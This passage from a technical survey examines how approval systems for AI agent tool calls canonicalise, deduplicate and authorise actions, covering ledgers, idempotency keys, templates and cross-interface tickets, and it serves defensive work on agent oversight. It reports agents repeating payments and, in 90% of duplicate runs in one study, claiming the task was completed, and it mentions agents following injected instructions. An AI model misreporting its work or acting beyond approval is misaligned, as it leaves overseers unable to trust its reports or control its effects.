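Spotify's username canonicaliser broke this rule. paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* gives the example of ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, a name written in unusual small capitals. The first pass turned it into `BIGBIRD` and the second turned that into `bigbird`, which could be another customer's username. An attacker who registered the odd name and asked to reset its password would get control of the other account. Spotify recalls that when a user reported the problem, its forum manager challenged the user to take over the manager's own account, and within minutes that account had a new playlist and a new password.

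The fault appeared after an upgrade to a Python library changed how the program handled some characters. A host and a sink running different versions of the same canonicaliser could therefore produce different forms for the same call, even if nobody had edited its rules. Both should run the same version, and a test should check that canonicalising every form a second time leaves it unchanged.

#### Executing the canonical form itself

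Running the canonical call, as the executor does in Xu and colleagues' system, protects more strongly than comparing digests. If E(x) is what happens when the tool runs x, then c(a) = c(b) implies E(c(a)) = E(c(b)), so the same thing happens whichever call the agent sends. An attacker gains nothing by getting approval for a and then sending b, because whatever made b different never reaches the tool.

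What runs may still differ from what the person meant to approve. In the copying example, the tool receives `cp my file backup` and has to split the string. If it splits at every space, it copies two files, `my` and `file`. An employee who approved copying the single file `my file` gets call b instead, even with no attacker involved.

No cleverer tool could avoid this. Suppose some program d could recover the original call from its canonical form, for both a and b. Then:

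**a = d(c(a)) = d(c(b)) = b.**

But a and b are different calls, so d cannot exist. If the tool guesses or applies a default, it will be wrong for at least one of them. Likewise, if a payment form leaves out the currency and the payment service always assumes dollars, an approved payment of 500 dinars goes out as 500 dollars. The canonical form in AWS's Version 1 probably couldn't be run at all, because the joined string doesn't show where any parameter begins.

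The approver therefore needs to see the canonical form, or a description that trusted code has made from it, instead of the agent's original call. The form must also be unambiguous. An approval screen that displayed `cp my file backup` would match what the tool received, but the employee couldn't tell whether the command would copy one file or two. Listing `my file` as a single item would show the difference, but a program can do this only if the adapter has kept the boundaries between arguments.

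Running the canonical form makes errors in the canonicaliser easier to find. Suppose the canonicaliser joins arguments into one string. If the tool runs the original call, the error may go unnoticed for years, because every legitimate command still works correctly and only a mismatched approval reveals the problem. If the tool runs the joined string, the first attempt to copy a file with a space in its name will fail or copy the wrong files, which ordinary testing is much more likely to catch. Developers should do this testing with harmless commands so that they don't discover the error through a deletion.

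#### Doing without a canonicaliser

Some engineers prefer to avoid canonicalisation where they can. In *Reconstruct Instead of Validating*, Valsorda says it introduces "a dangerous parse and serialize cycle" and prefers to sign the exact bytes that a program sends. He was writing about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. To identify a caller, Vault accepted almost an entire signed AWS request from the caller and forwarded it to AWS. Attackers could alter the request so that it reached a different AWS function, whose reply they could partly control. Valsorda's remedy is for Vault to accept only the date and the signature, which have to vary, and build the rest of the request from its own fixed values.

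A host can treat a payment the same way. It takes the payee, the amount and the few other fields that must come from the agent, checks each one, and builds the rest of the request itself. The agent then cannot add an unexpected field.

If the host also stores the pending request and executes the stored version, as the gateway of Kodathala and colleagues does, it can carry out the payment without deciding whether two calls are the same. A false match then can't move the approval to another call. The payment could still differ from what the user agreed to if the bank interprets the request differently from the host, or if the account behind a payee's alias has changed since the approval. The method also depends on the agent returning the stored request's identifier. If the agent loses the identifier, or restarts the task after a crash, it will send what looks like a new request, and the gateway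 will have to compare calls.

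## How can one approval be carried out twice when each token works only once?

A perfect canonicaliser doesn't prevent every misuse of an approval. Suppose again that the bank's acknowledgement of an approved $500 transfer to a supplier is lost. When the agent repeats its request, the *issuer*, the program that grants authorizations, treats it as new and follows the spent single-use token z₁ with a fresh one, z₂:

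```
token   tokens already used   result
z₁      none                  accepted, bank pays $500
        (acknowledgement lost)
z₂      z₁                    accepted, bank pays $500
```

Each token worked exactly once, and the supplier has $1,000. A list of used tokens shows only whether a particular token has been presented before, and z₂ had not. Signatures and short expiry times don't help either, because z₂ is genuine and new. The issuer needed to know when it created z₂ that the user's single approval had already been used, and a list of token identifiers doesn't record that.

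Xu and colleagues use the term *semantic replay* for cases where an authorization is carried out more times than its execution budget allows, although no token is used more than once. Their threat model lists seven ways in which a system can misuse an authorization, and tracking tokens stops only one, the reuse of an old token. The others include two programs using one approval at the same moment and a program repeating an action after a crash, both of which can happen without an attacker.

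### One record for each approval

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, keeps a lasting record of the approval itself:

**α = (σ, eᵤ, b)**

Here σ is the action identity, which leaves out context such as the session, and b is the execution budget. The *confirmation event* eᵤ identifies the occasion when the user agreed to the action shown on the screen.

The system stores these records in a database, the *ledger*, which allows only one record for each pair (σ, eᵤ). When the agent asks for the $500 transfer again, σ is the same, and so is eᵤ, because the user has confirmed only once. The issuer therefore finds the existing record and returns it without adding to the budget.

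This works only if the system recognises both parts of the pair. If the canonicaliser misses the match between the two requests, the second gets a new σ that isn't in the ledger. The old confirmation doesn't cover it, so the user is asked to confirm again, and may well do so if the first payment seems to have failed. The approval software must also recognise when the same answer to a prompt arrives twice, and give both copies the same eᵤ. If a phone with a poor connection sends one tap twice and the server assigns two identifiers, the user has in effect approved two transfers.

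Each use that the budget allows is a *slot*, which passes through three states:

**Issued → Prepared → Committed**

A slot marked Issued is available for use. Before calling the bank, the program that executes the call sends the ledger a request to change the slot to Prepared. The ledger makes the change in one indivisible step, and only if the slot is still Issued and nobody has revoked it, so if eight programs try at once, at most one succeeds. The ledger also computes a key k for that slot. The program sends the bank the canonical call with k attached, and the bank returns a receipt containing the same key. The ledger checks the receipt and marks the slot Committed.

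The middle state is necessary because the ledger and the bank are separate systems, which generally can't update their records in a single transaction. Suppose the ledger had only "unused" and "used". If it marked the approval as used before calling the bank, a crash in between would leave the supplier unpaid, and the ledger would block the retry. If it marked the approval after the call, a crash in between could leave it marked unused although the money had gone. "Prepared" means the transfer may or may not have happened. After a crash, the program finds the slot in that state and sends the call again with the same k.

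### Why the bank has to honour the key

That second call is safe only if the bank recognises k as an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a sink detect a repeated request. A bank that honours the key stores it with the result of the first call. When the key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. A bank that ignores the key makes a second transfer, and the ledger then shows one use while the account shows two payments. The complete guarantee is a chain of limits:

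**effects ≤ uses admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ b**

The ledger can enforce the last two limits by itself. The first depends on the bank.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the account before paying again, however often, cannot guarantee exactly one payment unless somebody knows how long a request can stay in transit. Consider an agent that looks for the transfer after a timeout and, if it finds none, sends the request again within time T. In one case the original request has vanished, so sending it again is right. In the other it is waiting in a queue, and the bank will process it after a delay δ. Let λ be the time a completed transfer takes to appear in the account's records. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases until it acts. It therefore resends the request in both, and in the second case it pays twice.

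Waiting works when the delay has a short, known limit. Li tested agents in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. When a delayed request always took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs. In a version where every service accepted idempotency keys and a program attached them, the figure was 94%, and the average run took a minute and a half.

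*UndoBench* (2026) also supports putting the check in the service. It recorded no duplicate effects in 960 runs when all 12 test workflows had deduplication on the server.

*RetryBench* (2026) points out that Stripe's guarantee depends on how long Stripe retains a key and on whether the parameters match. If a program crashes and resumes after the sink has deleted k, the sink will treat the retry as a new request.

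Suppressing a duplicate also doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. In the crash tests of *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), three simpler designs repeated an effect in 33 of 50 trials under each condition, and the full design never did. When the researchers switched off only the step that reconciles records after a crash, the system still suppressed duplicates but no longer resolved uncertain outcomes. In CapLease, the equivalent would be a slot that stayed Prepared indefinitely, leaving it unclear whether the supplier had been paid.

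### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents make these repeated requests. They gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three random seeds, for 3 × 282 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%:

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
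| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rate for each model family was between 36% and 44%, so the problem isn't limited to one developer's models. An issuer that tracked only identifiers rejected z₁ every time but granted a new z₂ for all 4,036 repeated requests. CapLease blocked all of those requests without blocking any legitimate first action.

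These rates count requests, not double payments, and a careful agent may do better. Li explicitly told agents to do everything exactly once and gave most of them a way to look up what had happened. After a lost acknowledgement, six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

But the frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs where the original request was still in transit, the case that the proof covers, and in 74% of runs where the network delivered one request twice. An agent can't prevent the second kind of duplicate by being careful afterwards, because it receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check. Single-use tokens would help there if the sink checked them, because both copies would carry the same token.

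The agent may not tell the user about the mistake. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, Li's agents reported completing the task.

### Single-use grants and the server ledger

Xu and colleagues also compared several controls on 282 scripted workflows. Each workflow included an unauthorized first action, a change to the arguments after approval, a request for a fresh token, and a second use of the same token. One control was SUDP, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) designed to let an agent use a password or access key without holding it.

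In SUDP, a separate program called the *custodian* keeps the secret. The agent proposes an operation o, and the custodian creates a random value r that works once. The *authorizer*, typically a person with a phone, reviews the operation and signs a digest that covers both:

**β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))**

The custodian receives the signed grant and uses up r as soon as it tries to redeem the grant, even if a later check fails. It then performs the operation with the secret. The operation includes its own execution budget, which can be one, a larger number or unlimited.

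The table gives the share of workflows in which each failure got through:

| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token for a spent approval | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CapLease without an authority check | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CapLease with an authority check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
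| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An authority check decides whether an action is allowed, not how many times it may happen. Three published systems that make such checks, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, stopped between 89% and 99% of the unauthorized first actions but none of the repeats.

In the SUDP experiment, an equivalent second request received a fresh grant under the same confirmation event, but the protocol that Yu and colleagues specify requires a new signature from the authorizer for every grant. If the authorizer is a person, the agent can't get a second grant silently, because the person has to approve the $500 again. The failure applies most clearly where software signs automatically based on an earlier confirmation, and SUDP allows the authorizer to be another agent. A person can still be misled, because the custodian doesn't compare the new request with payments that have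 already gone through.

Server Ledger, in the last row of the table, keeps the same records as CapLease and uses the same three states. CapLease gives the executing program a *manifest*, an authenticated copy of the record's details, whereas Server Ledger gives it only a reference and checks each operation on the server. The two performed equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record and not from the design of the token. A team could get the same protection from an ordinary transactional database.

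Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the process under 12,000 schedules and tested budgets of one, two, five and ten. Neither test exceeded a budget as long as the sink honoured the key. With a control sink that ignored the key, duplicates appeared when the sink acted but the process failed before receiving the receipt. The ledger had admitted one use, and the retry repeated the effect. The researchers scripted these tests around the failures that CapLease is meant to stop, so the results are evidence that the implementation works as designed, but they don't show how often such failures happen in practice.

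### A second payment that looks like a retry

A system can also suppress repeats too eagerly. *Faramesh* recognises a duplicate by the digest h of its canonical action. Unless a policy explicitly permits repeats, an action A may run only under this condition:

**Execute(A) exactly when the decision is PERMIT and h is not marked as consumed.**

In a test of this rule, 64 concurrent workers submitted a million copies of one request, and the system never executed it twice. Because the test contained only duplicates, a system that wrongly refused every later payment of the same kind would also have passed.

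Suppose the supplier sends a second invoice for $500. The agent calls `transfer_funds` with the same payee, amount and currency as before, so the canonical form and h are the same. *Faramesh* treats the call as a duplicate, and the supplier doesn't get paid. The agent receives the same decision record as it did for the first call, so it may conclude that the second payment has gone through.

The canonicaliser hasn't made an error. The two calls ask for the same thing, and a correct canonicaliser should give them the same form:

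**c(first transfer) = c(retry) = c(second invoice)**

A rule based only on the form and the record of past forms must treat the retry and the second invoice alike. Refusing both leaves the second invoice unpaid, while allowing both means that a lost acknowledgement leads to a double payment. A policy exception that permits repeated transfers prevents the first error but allows the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires other information, such as the number of unpaid invoices.

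The timing of when the system marks h as consumed also matters. One passage of *Faramesh* ties the mark to the final decision and another to the execution. If the system marks h at the decision, a crash before the payment could block a transfer that never happened. If it marks h upon execution, a crash after the payment but before the mark could let the money move twice. CapLease's Prepared state covers this same gap.

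### Identity of action and identity of occasion

The identity of an action establishes what a call would do. The identity of an *occasion* establishes which intended instance of that action the call belongs to. A system needs both to respond correctly to a second request:

| Second request | Same action? | Same occasion? | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry after a lost acknowledgement | yes | yes | Return the first result |
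| Payment of a second $500 invoice | yes | no | Treat it as a new payment |
| Retry with a different payee | no | yes | Refuse it |
| Payment to another supplier | no | no | Treat it as a new payment |

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which every request has a unique identifier for the occasion and a separate digest of its content. If both match an earlier completed request, the system returns the earlier receipt. If the identifier matches but the digest doesn't, the system rejects the request. The billing service in Li's simulation, modelled on Stripe, treats a repeated key in the same way.

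In CapLease, the confirmation event eᵤ identifies the occasion, so confirming the second invoice creates a new record even though σ hasn't changed. A budget above one brings back some of the ambiguity. Suppose the user approves two $500 transfers with a single confirmation, and the agent crashes after the first without learning that it succeeded. When the agent asks again, one use remains, so the ledger could let it pay the first invoice again. The total stays within what the user approved, but if the supplier has meanwhile cancelled the second invoice, the company has overpaid by $500.

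Some systems use time to tell a new request from a retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute an idempotency key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a "timestamp bucket", the fixed period containing the timestamp. With one-hour buckets, two genuine $500 payments at 10:05 and 10:40 would get the same key. If an agent paid at 10:59 and retried at 11:01, and the program recomputed the key, the retry would get a different one.

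Remembering requests for a short time can prevent duplicates when retries are quick. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which a service started a job but a proxy reported a failure, and the sender repeated the identical request eight seconds later. The developers fixed this by storing each sender and the exact bytes of its request for 30 seconds, and answering any repeat in that time with the original response. This would have caught the retry, but it would miss one from an agent that took a minute to restart, and it would suppress a deliberate repeat made within 30 seconds.

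The model could supply an identifier for each occasion, but it may not reuse that identifier when retrying. Li found that 432 retries of delayed requests reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both led to duplicates. The sink couldn't connect the new key with the old one, just as the issuer couldn't connect z₂ with z₁. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) also concludes that identifiers from the model alone are unreliable. It warns against matching calls by content as an alternative, because this may suppress writes the task requires when every call is supposed to add something.

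Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one fixed key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry. The software then has to determine which calls belong to the same intended action, which it can't do from two identical calls alone. It can use a record that existed before the agent made either call, such as the user's confirmation or an entry in the accounts system. An invoice number is enough if the company pays each invoice once. If it pays invoice `INV-1042` in two instalments of $250, each instalment needs its own identifier.

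## Should an approval cover an equivalent call, or should the agent ask again?

A confirmation or an invoice number can establish that a second call belongs to the same occasion as the first, but the second call may still differ from the one somebody approved. Suppose a manager approves this call, which lets a new colleague, Ana, read the source code of the company's billing system:

```json
{
  "name": "set_access",
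  "arguments": {
    "repository": "acme/billing",
    "user": "ana",
    "role": "read"
  }
}
```

The connection drops before the call reaches the service that hosts the code, so the agent tries again. It might send any of these requests:

| Later request | Same effect as the approved call? |
|---|---|
| The same fields in a different order | Yes |
| Ana's email address in place of her username | Yes, if both belong to one account |
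| The same change through the command line | Yes, if the command adds no defaults of its own |
| `write` in place of `read` | No |
| The original text, after somebody has moved the name `acme/billing` to another repository | No |

Ideally, requests with the same effect as an approved one would go through without the agent asking again, and the others would wait until the manager had seen them.

### Any change needs a new approval

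The simplest rule accepts a retry only if its arguments are identical to the approved ones. *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule between the model and the tool. A layer outside the application records the tool name and arguments that the model requests, and blocks any outgoing call that differs. A dishonest application therefore can't change the destination of a transfer on its way to the bank. The check needs no knowledge of the tool, so it avoids the errors that alias tables or rules about defaults could introduce.

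If the host compares parsed data, the reordered request passes. The requests that use Ana's email address or the command line do not, so the manager gets a second card for a change already approved. The rule stops `write`, but it accepts the original text after the repository's name has moved, because the arguments haven't changed. El Helou and colleagues also point out that if hidden instructions cause the model itself to request a harmful transfer, the outgoing call matches the request and passes.

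The value of asking again depends on how carefully people answer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 130 (64%) said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who said this was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

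Among the 105 developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who didn't. That association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. An approval card that showed the repository's access list before and after the change might therefore work better than one that showed the arguments. However, the survey relied on volunteers' reports of their own habits and can't establish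 causation.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found much the same. Of 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The paper also cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of its prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, however, if most requests are harmless.

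People seem to pay most attention where the risk looks greatest, since 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely. Repeated questions could weaken that habit. A manager who has just approved Ana's read access twice, because the agent used her email address the second time, may mistake a third request for another repeat and miss the word `write`.

#### Do fewer prompts lead to better answers?

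*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that asking less often would help. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

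| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Neither of the two groups that saw fewer prompts blocked more of the unrequested actions. People also chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 standing rules, so the rules settled little in advance.

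The comparison is imperfect because people who chose "never" for private messages got no prompts about them, so the people who answered those prompts were the more willing ones. Some participants also joined the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. More importantly for Ana's case, Yan removed prompts about different actions, whereas accepting equivalent calls would remove only second questions about the same change, which no experiment described here tests directly.

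Exact matching can also lead users who are tired of prompts to approve much broader patterns. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), command-line agents save each approval as an exact command pattern, which doesn't cover other commands of similar risk. Once a user broadens the pattern, every command that matches it runs without another check. If the manager replaced Ana's name and role with wildcards, the agent could give anybody any role in the repository.

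### Approving a declared set of calls

A person can instead approve a set of calls with stated limits. The signed instructions in the system of Weng and colleagues are *templates*, each of which names a tool, fixes some arguments and leaves slots for others. A slot may require a certain type of value or a value from a list. A template for the repository might be:

```
tool         set_access
repository   "acme/billing"
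role         "read"
user         one of "ana", "ana@acme.example", "ben"
```

For a template T and a call a, the system checks whether **Satisfy(T, a) = 1**, meaning that the call meets every constraint in the template. It doesn't compare the call's digest with an approved one. Hashes protect the templates themselves. In a workflow of several steps, each block contains one template and the hash of the next block:

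```
block i     =  canon(Tᵢ) ‖ H(block i+1)
signature covers  H(block 1) ‖ number of blocks
```

Here canon writes a template as a fixed sequence of bytes. Each block contains the hash of the next, so changing a template changes the hash of its block and of every block before it, back to the signature. The system checks each block's hash before releasing its template. Weng and colleagues found that a version that checked the signature but not the chain accepted a workflow with two steps swapped, another with an altered block and a third with an extra block at the end.

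The template accepts Ana's email address because somebody listed it. It also accepts Ben, although giving Ben access is a different action. Calls that satisfy a template don't have to be equivalent to each other, just as an approval for "anything up to $501" covers payments of different amounts. Whoever writes the template only has to decide which values are acceptable, without solving the equivalence problem. But the template still accepts the original text after the repository's name has moved, and it rejects the command-line version because it names a different tool.

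The experiments provide good evidence for fixed arguments. On 30 office tasks with injected instructions, an undefended agent followed the attacker in six, and an agent restricted by signed instructions did so in none. The restricted agent also fully completed four tasks, while the undefended agent completed one. However, the tested version required the JSON arguments to match exactly, so the results don't show how much variation a slot can allow before an attacker can exploit it.

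Templates also require someone to know the steps beforehand. Weng and colleagues therefore exclude open-ended agents such as coding assistants, and a coding assistant is the kind of agent that might change a repository's access rights.

ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, needs less planning. One consent, for example to read-only operations inside a workspace, covers later commands with the same or a narrower risk profile. The system asks again if the effect or scope widens. However, a language model extracts the properties being compared, so the guarantee holds for the model's description of a command, not necessarily for the command itself. The rules also can't express a time limit such as "for today".

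### Comparing requests by type

The same question arises in OAuth when one application requests access to another application a second time. The user may have approved several rights, and the application may now need only some of them. The server must determine whether the new request covers more or fewer rights than the old one.

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an IETF standards document by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, describes access requests as JSON objects. Each object must have a `type`, which determines what other fields it may contain. The document states that there is "no standardized mechanism to compare two arbitrary authorization detail requests", because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. It also advises servers not to rely on simple object comparison in most cases, since fields can interact.

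Each type therefore needs its own rules for comparing a new request with an earlier approval. In one of the RFC's examples, a customer has let an application list bank accounts and read their balances and transactions, and the application now asks only to list accounts. The server checks that the earlier approval contains an object of the same type, that its actions include `list_accounts`, and that it covers every location in the new request. In one service, `write` access includes `read`, so an approval to write also covers a request to read, but another service might treat the two as separate rights.

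Write access covers read access, but not the reverse. A canonical form can't express a rule like this by itself, because it only shows whether two requests are equal, and equality works in both directions. If a system gave the two requests the same form so that an approval to write would cover reading, an approval to read would also cover writing. The system can still canonicalise each field first, but it then has to compare the fields using rules that specify which values permit more than others.

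A call that grants less access than the manager approved can still do harm. An application that holds write access and asks for read access gives up some of its access, but the `set_access` tool replaces whatever role a person has. If Ben can already write to the repository, and the manager approves `write` for him but the agent sends `read`, the call takes away access that Ben needs. A type for this tool should let `write` cover `read` only if the tool never removes rights.

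Lists can make an approval broader than it looks. Under the RFC's common fields, an object that lists several actions and several kinds of data requests every combination:

| One object | Two objects |
|---|---|
| `read`, `write` for `contacts`, `photos` | `read` for `contacts`; `write` for `photos` |
| Allows writing to contacts | Doesn't allow writing to contacts |

If an approval listed Ana and Ben in one list and `read` and `write` in another, the agent could give either person either role. A manager who wanted Ana to read and Ben to write would have to approve two separate objects, one for each person.

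Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to reject unknown types and fields, and a canonicaliser should do the same. For an agent's tools, someone would still have to write comparison rules for each type, including a rule for whether an email address and a username can refer to the same person.

### The same decision but a new ticket

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* requires a new ticket for a request made through a different interface, but not necessarily a new decision by a person. Zhu and Wang give the example of read access to a repository, which an agent might request in a dialog box, on the command line or through an API. If the requests have the same effect in the current state, the policy must treat them alike.

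Execution has two stages, *prepare* and *commit*. Both rely on a *grant*, a record of what the agent may do and between which times. Suppose the manager's approval has produced a grant for Ana's read access, and the agent fills in the dialog. In the prepare stage, the system:

1. finds the dialog in its list of registered routes and checks that the list is current;
2. converts the agent's input into a canonical effect;
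3. checks the effect against the grant, and against what the agent has done before;
4. reads the current state from the authoritative source;
5. stores a ticket.

The third step looks at earlier actions because two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. If an agent reads a confidential document and then sends its contents to an outsider, the system counts the second action as a disclosure too. The main entries in the ticket for Ana's access might be:

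```
route      dialog
effect     H(Ana may read acme/billing)
grant      H(grant)
version    7              of the repository's access record
target     repo-5521      the repository behind the name
history    H(effects carried out so far)
key        H(task, request)
```

In the commit stage, the system converts the action and reads the state again. It refuses if any entry has changed, the grant has expired or the policy no longer allows the effect. Otherwise it uses up the ticket and the key and makes the change in one indivisible step. The hosting service returns a receipt, and the version becomes 8. If the receipt gets lost, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, because a denial would suggest that nothing had happened.

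#### When the route or the state changes

If the dialog freezes and the agent switches to the command line, the system cancels the old ticket but leaves the key unused, so the agent can prepare the command-line version under the same task and request. The policy gives the same decision for the same grant and state, and the protocol doesn't require the manager to approve again. If the dialog had actually succeeded, the key would already be used and the command would fail at commit, so switching interfaces can't make the same request happen twice.

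Suppose a colleague gives Ana write access after the agent has prepared the call. Carrying out the approved call would now reduce her role to `read`, but the system refuses because the version has changed. It also refuses if the name `acme/billing` now refers to another repository, because the target has changed. Exact matching, templates and comparison by type all miss that case unless they also check the state.

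The state check is deliberately coarse. Giving Ben access changes the version of the repository's access record, so a ticket for Ana goes out of date even though the change has nothing to do with her. The history entry is coarser still, because if the agent prepares two changes and commits one, the history changes and the other ticket goes out of date. The agent must then prepare that change again, which takes time but needs no further attention from the manager while the grant is valid.

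The ticket protects only the interval between prepare and commit, not the time between the manager's approval and prepare. If the grant identifies the repository only by name, and that name is reassigned to another repository, the agent can prepare again and receive a ticket for the new one. The grant should therefore contain the repository's permanent identifier. EffectMatch is stricter, since it invalidates the approval itself when the target changes.

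#### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scripted scenarios in two versions of the system, for 3,464 traces:

| Scenario | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action within the grant | 960 | All committed |
| Action outside the grant | 960 | All denied |
| Forbidden action through another interface | 768 | All denied |
| Change of interface after prepare | 192 | All committed with a new ticket |
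| Change of state after prepare | 192 | All denied |
| Unregistered interface | 192 | All denied |
| Confidential read, then a message to an outsider | 200 | All messages denied |

Another 168 tests covered 14 faults at the commit stage for each of 12 families of effects, and all gave the intended result. In 132, the system refused before anything happened, for example because the state had changed or someone had altered the grant. In 24, an attempt to repeat a completed action had no second effect. In the other 12, the action took place but the receipt was missing, and the system reported an indeterminate outcome.

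The researchers also wrote adapters for events shaped like those of two public projects, WeaveBench and Magentic-UI. The adapters accepted all 48 valid events and rejected all 15 with missing or wrong information. However, each valid event included an extra record that neither project produces, and the researchers did not run the system inside either project.

These results show that the program follows its rules, but they are weaker evidence that each rule prevents harm. Without the checks on route, state and history, the system classified 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly. The 292 errors involved 96 changes of interface, 96 changes of state and 100 disclosures. The changes of interface counted as errors only because the expected outcome required a new ticket, even though both interfaces had the same effect. Measuring how much protection the new ticket gives would require testing interfaces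 that differ in some way the normalisers overlook.

The proofs rest on nine assumptions, including correct normalisers. The list of routes must match the real system exactly, because an unlisted command could bypass every check. The state must come from a source that the agent can't influence, and labels on confidential data must survive a change of interface. For many companies, the hardest assumption to meet is probably that the sink can compare the state, use up the ticket and make the change in one indivisible step. A company can build this into its own service but not into a bank's or an outside code host's. If the host offers only an ordinary API, somebody can still change Ana's role between the last check and the call. Zhu and Wang have kept their implementation and traces private, so other researchers can't rerun the tests.

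### Can one form serve permissions and prohibitions?

Approvals are only half of the problem, because the same company may also have prohibitions. Suppose it forbids the agent to let Ben, now a contractor, read `acme/billing`. The ban has to apply whether the agent uses Ben's username, his email address or the command line. Write x ≡ y when two calls have the same effect in the current state. The two uses then need opposite guarantees from a canonicaliser c:

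```
permission     c(x) = c(y)   implies   x ≡ y
prohibition    x ≡ y         implies   c(x) = c(y)
```

A correct canonicaliser meets both conditions, which rule out false matches and missed matches respectively. An execution budget needs the second condition too.

The program can't always tell whom an address belongs to. Suppose the agent requests access for `b.reed@mail.example`, which might belong to Ben or to somebody else. The safe choice is to treat the address as Ben's when applying the ban, but to keep it separate from every known person when checking for an approval, even though the agent may then have to ask the manager again.

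Grouping doubtful cases is harder than it sounds, because canonical forms must respect transitivity. If the address might be Ana's or Ben's, a form that groups it with both also groups Ana with Ben:

**c(Ana) = c(address) = c(Ben)**

The ban on Ben would then block Ana as well. With many unresolved addresses, the form for prohibitions could omit the recipient entirely. If the program refuses the address instead, it avoids this problem and can use one form for both purposes on the calls it accepts, although some legitimate requests will fail.

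Declining to decide works only if the program can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Yan tested a language model that labels tools by their consequences, such as deleting or spending, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Most of the dangerous mistakes were made with high confidence, so sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the failures only from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%.

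#### When one call makes several changes

Even a perfect test of equivalence wouldn't enforce the ban on Ben. The agent could add him to a `finance` team whose members can read both `acme/billing` and `acme/payroll`. That isn't equivalent to giving him access to the billing code, because it also gives him access to payroll. A prohibition has to cover any call that includes the forbidden change, whereas an approval has to exclude any call that goes beyond the approved changes. The approval for Ana therefore doesn't cover adding her to `finance`.

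Let E(x) be the set of changes that a call x would make, A the approved changes and F the forbidden ones:

```
permission     E(x) ⊆ A        every change has approval
prohibition    E(x) ∩ F = ∅    no change is forbidden
```

Ana's call fails because E(x) contains access to the payroll code, which is not in A. Ben's fails because E(x) contains access to the billing code, which is in F. Yan's software applies a simple version of the second test. A tool can have several labels, and if their rules conflict, the most restrictive rule applies.

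One canonical record can support both tests if it lists the changes separately. A single digest of the whole list can't, because a program can't search it for one forbidden change. Listing the changes also removes much of the conflict over doubtful cases. When unsure, the program should list every change the call might make. If that list stays within A and contains nothing from F, the same is true of the changes that actually happen, so overstating the effect is safe for both permissions and prohibitions.

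The method has two awkward cases. The first is an approval for changes that make sense only together. If the manager approves replacing Ben with Ana as the repository's owner, a call that only removes Ben passes the first test but leaves the repository without an owner. For such an approval, the system must require the call to make all the approved changes. The second is a shell script, whose possible changes may include almost anything the agent's account can do. A complete list of those changes would fail both tests, so the agent would have to ask again.

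## How well do canonicalisers perform, and who must be trusted to write them?

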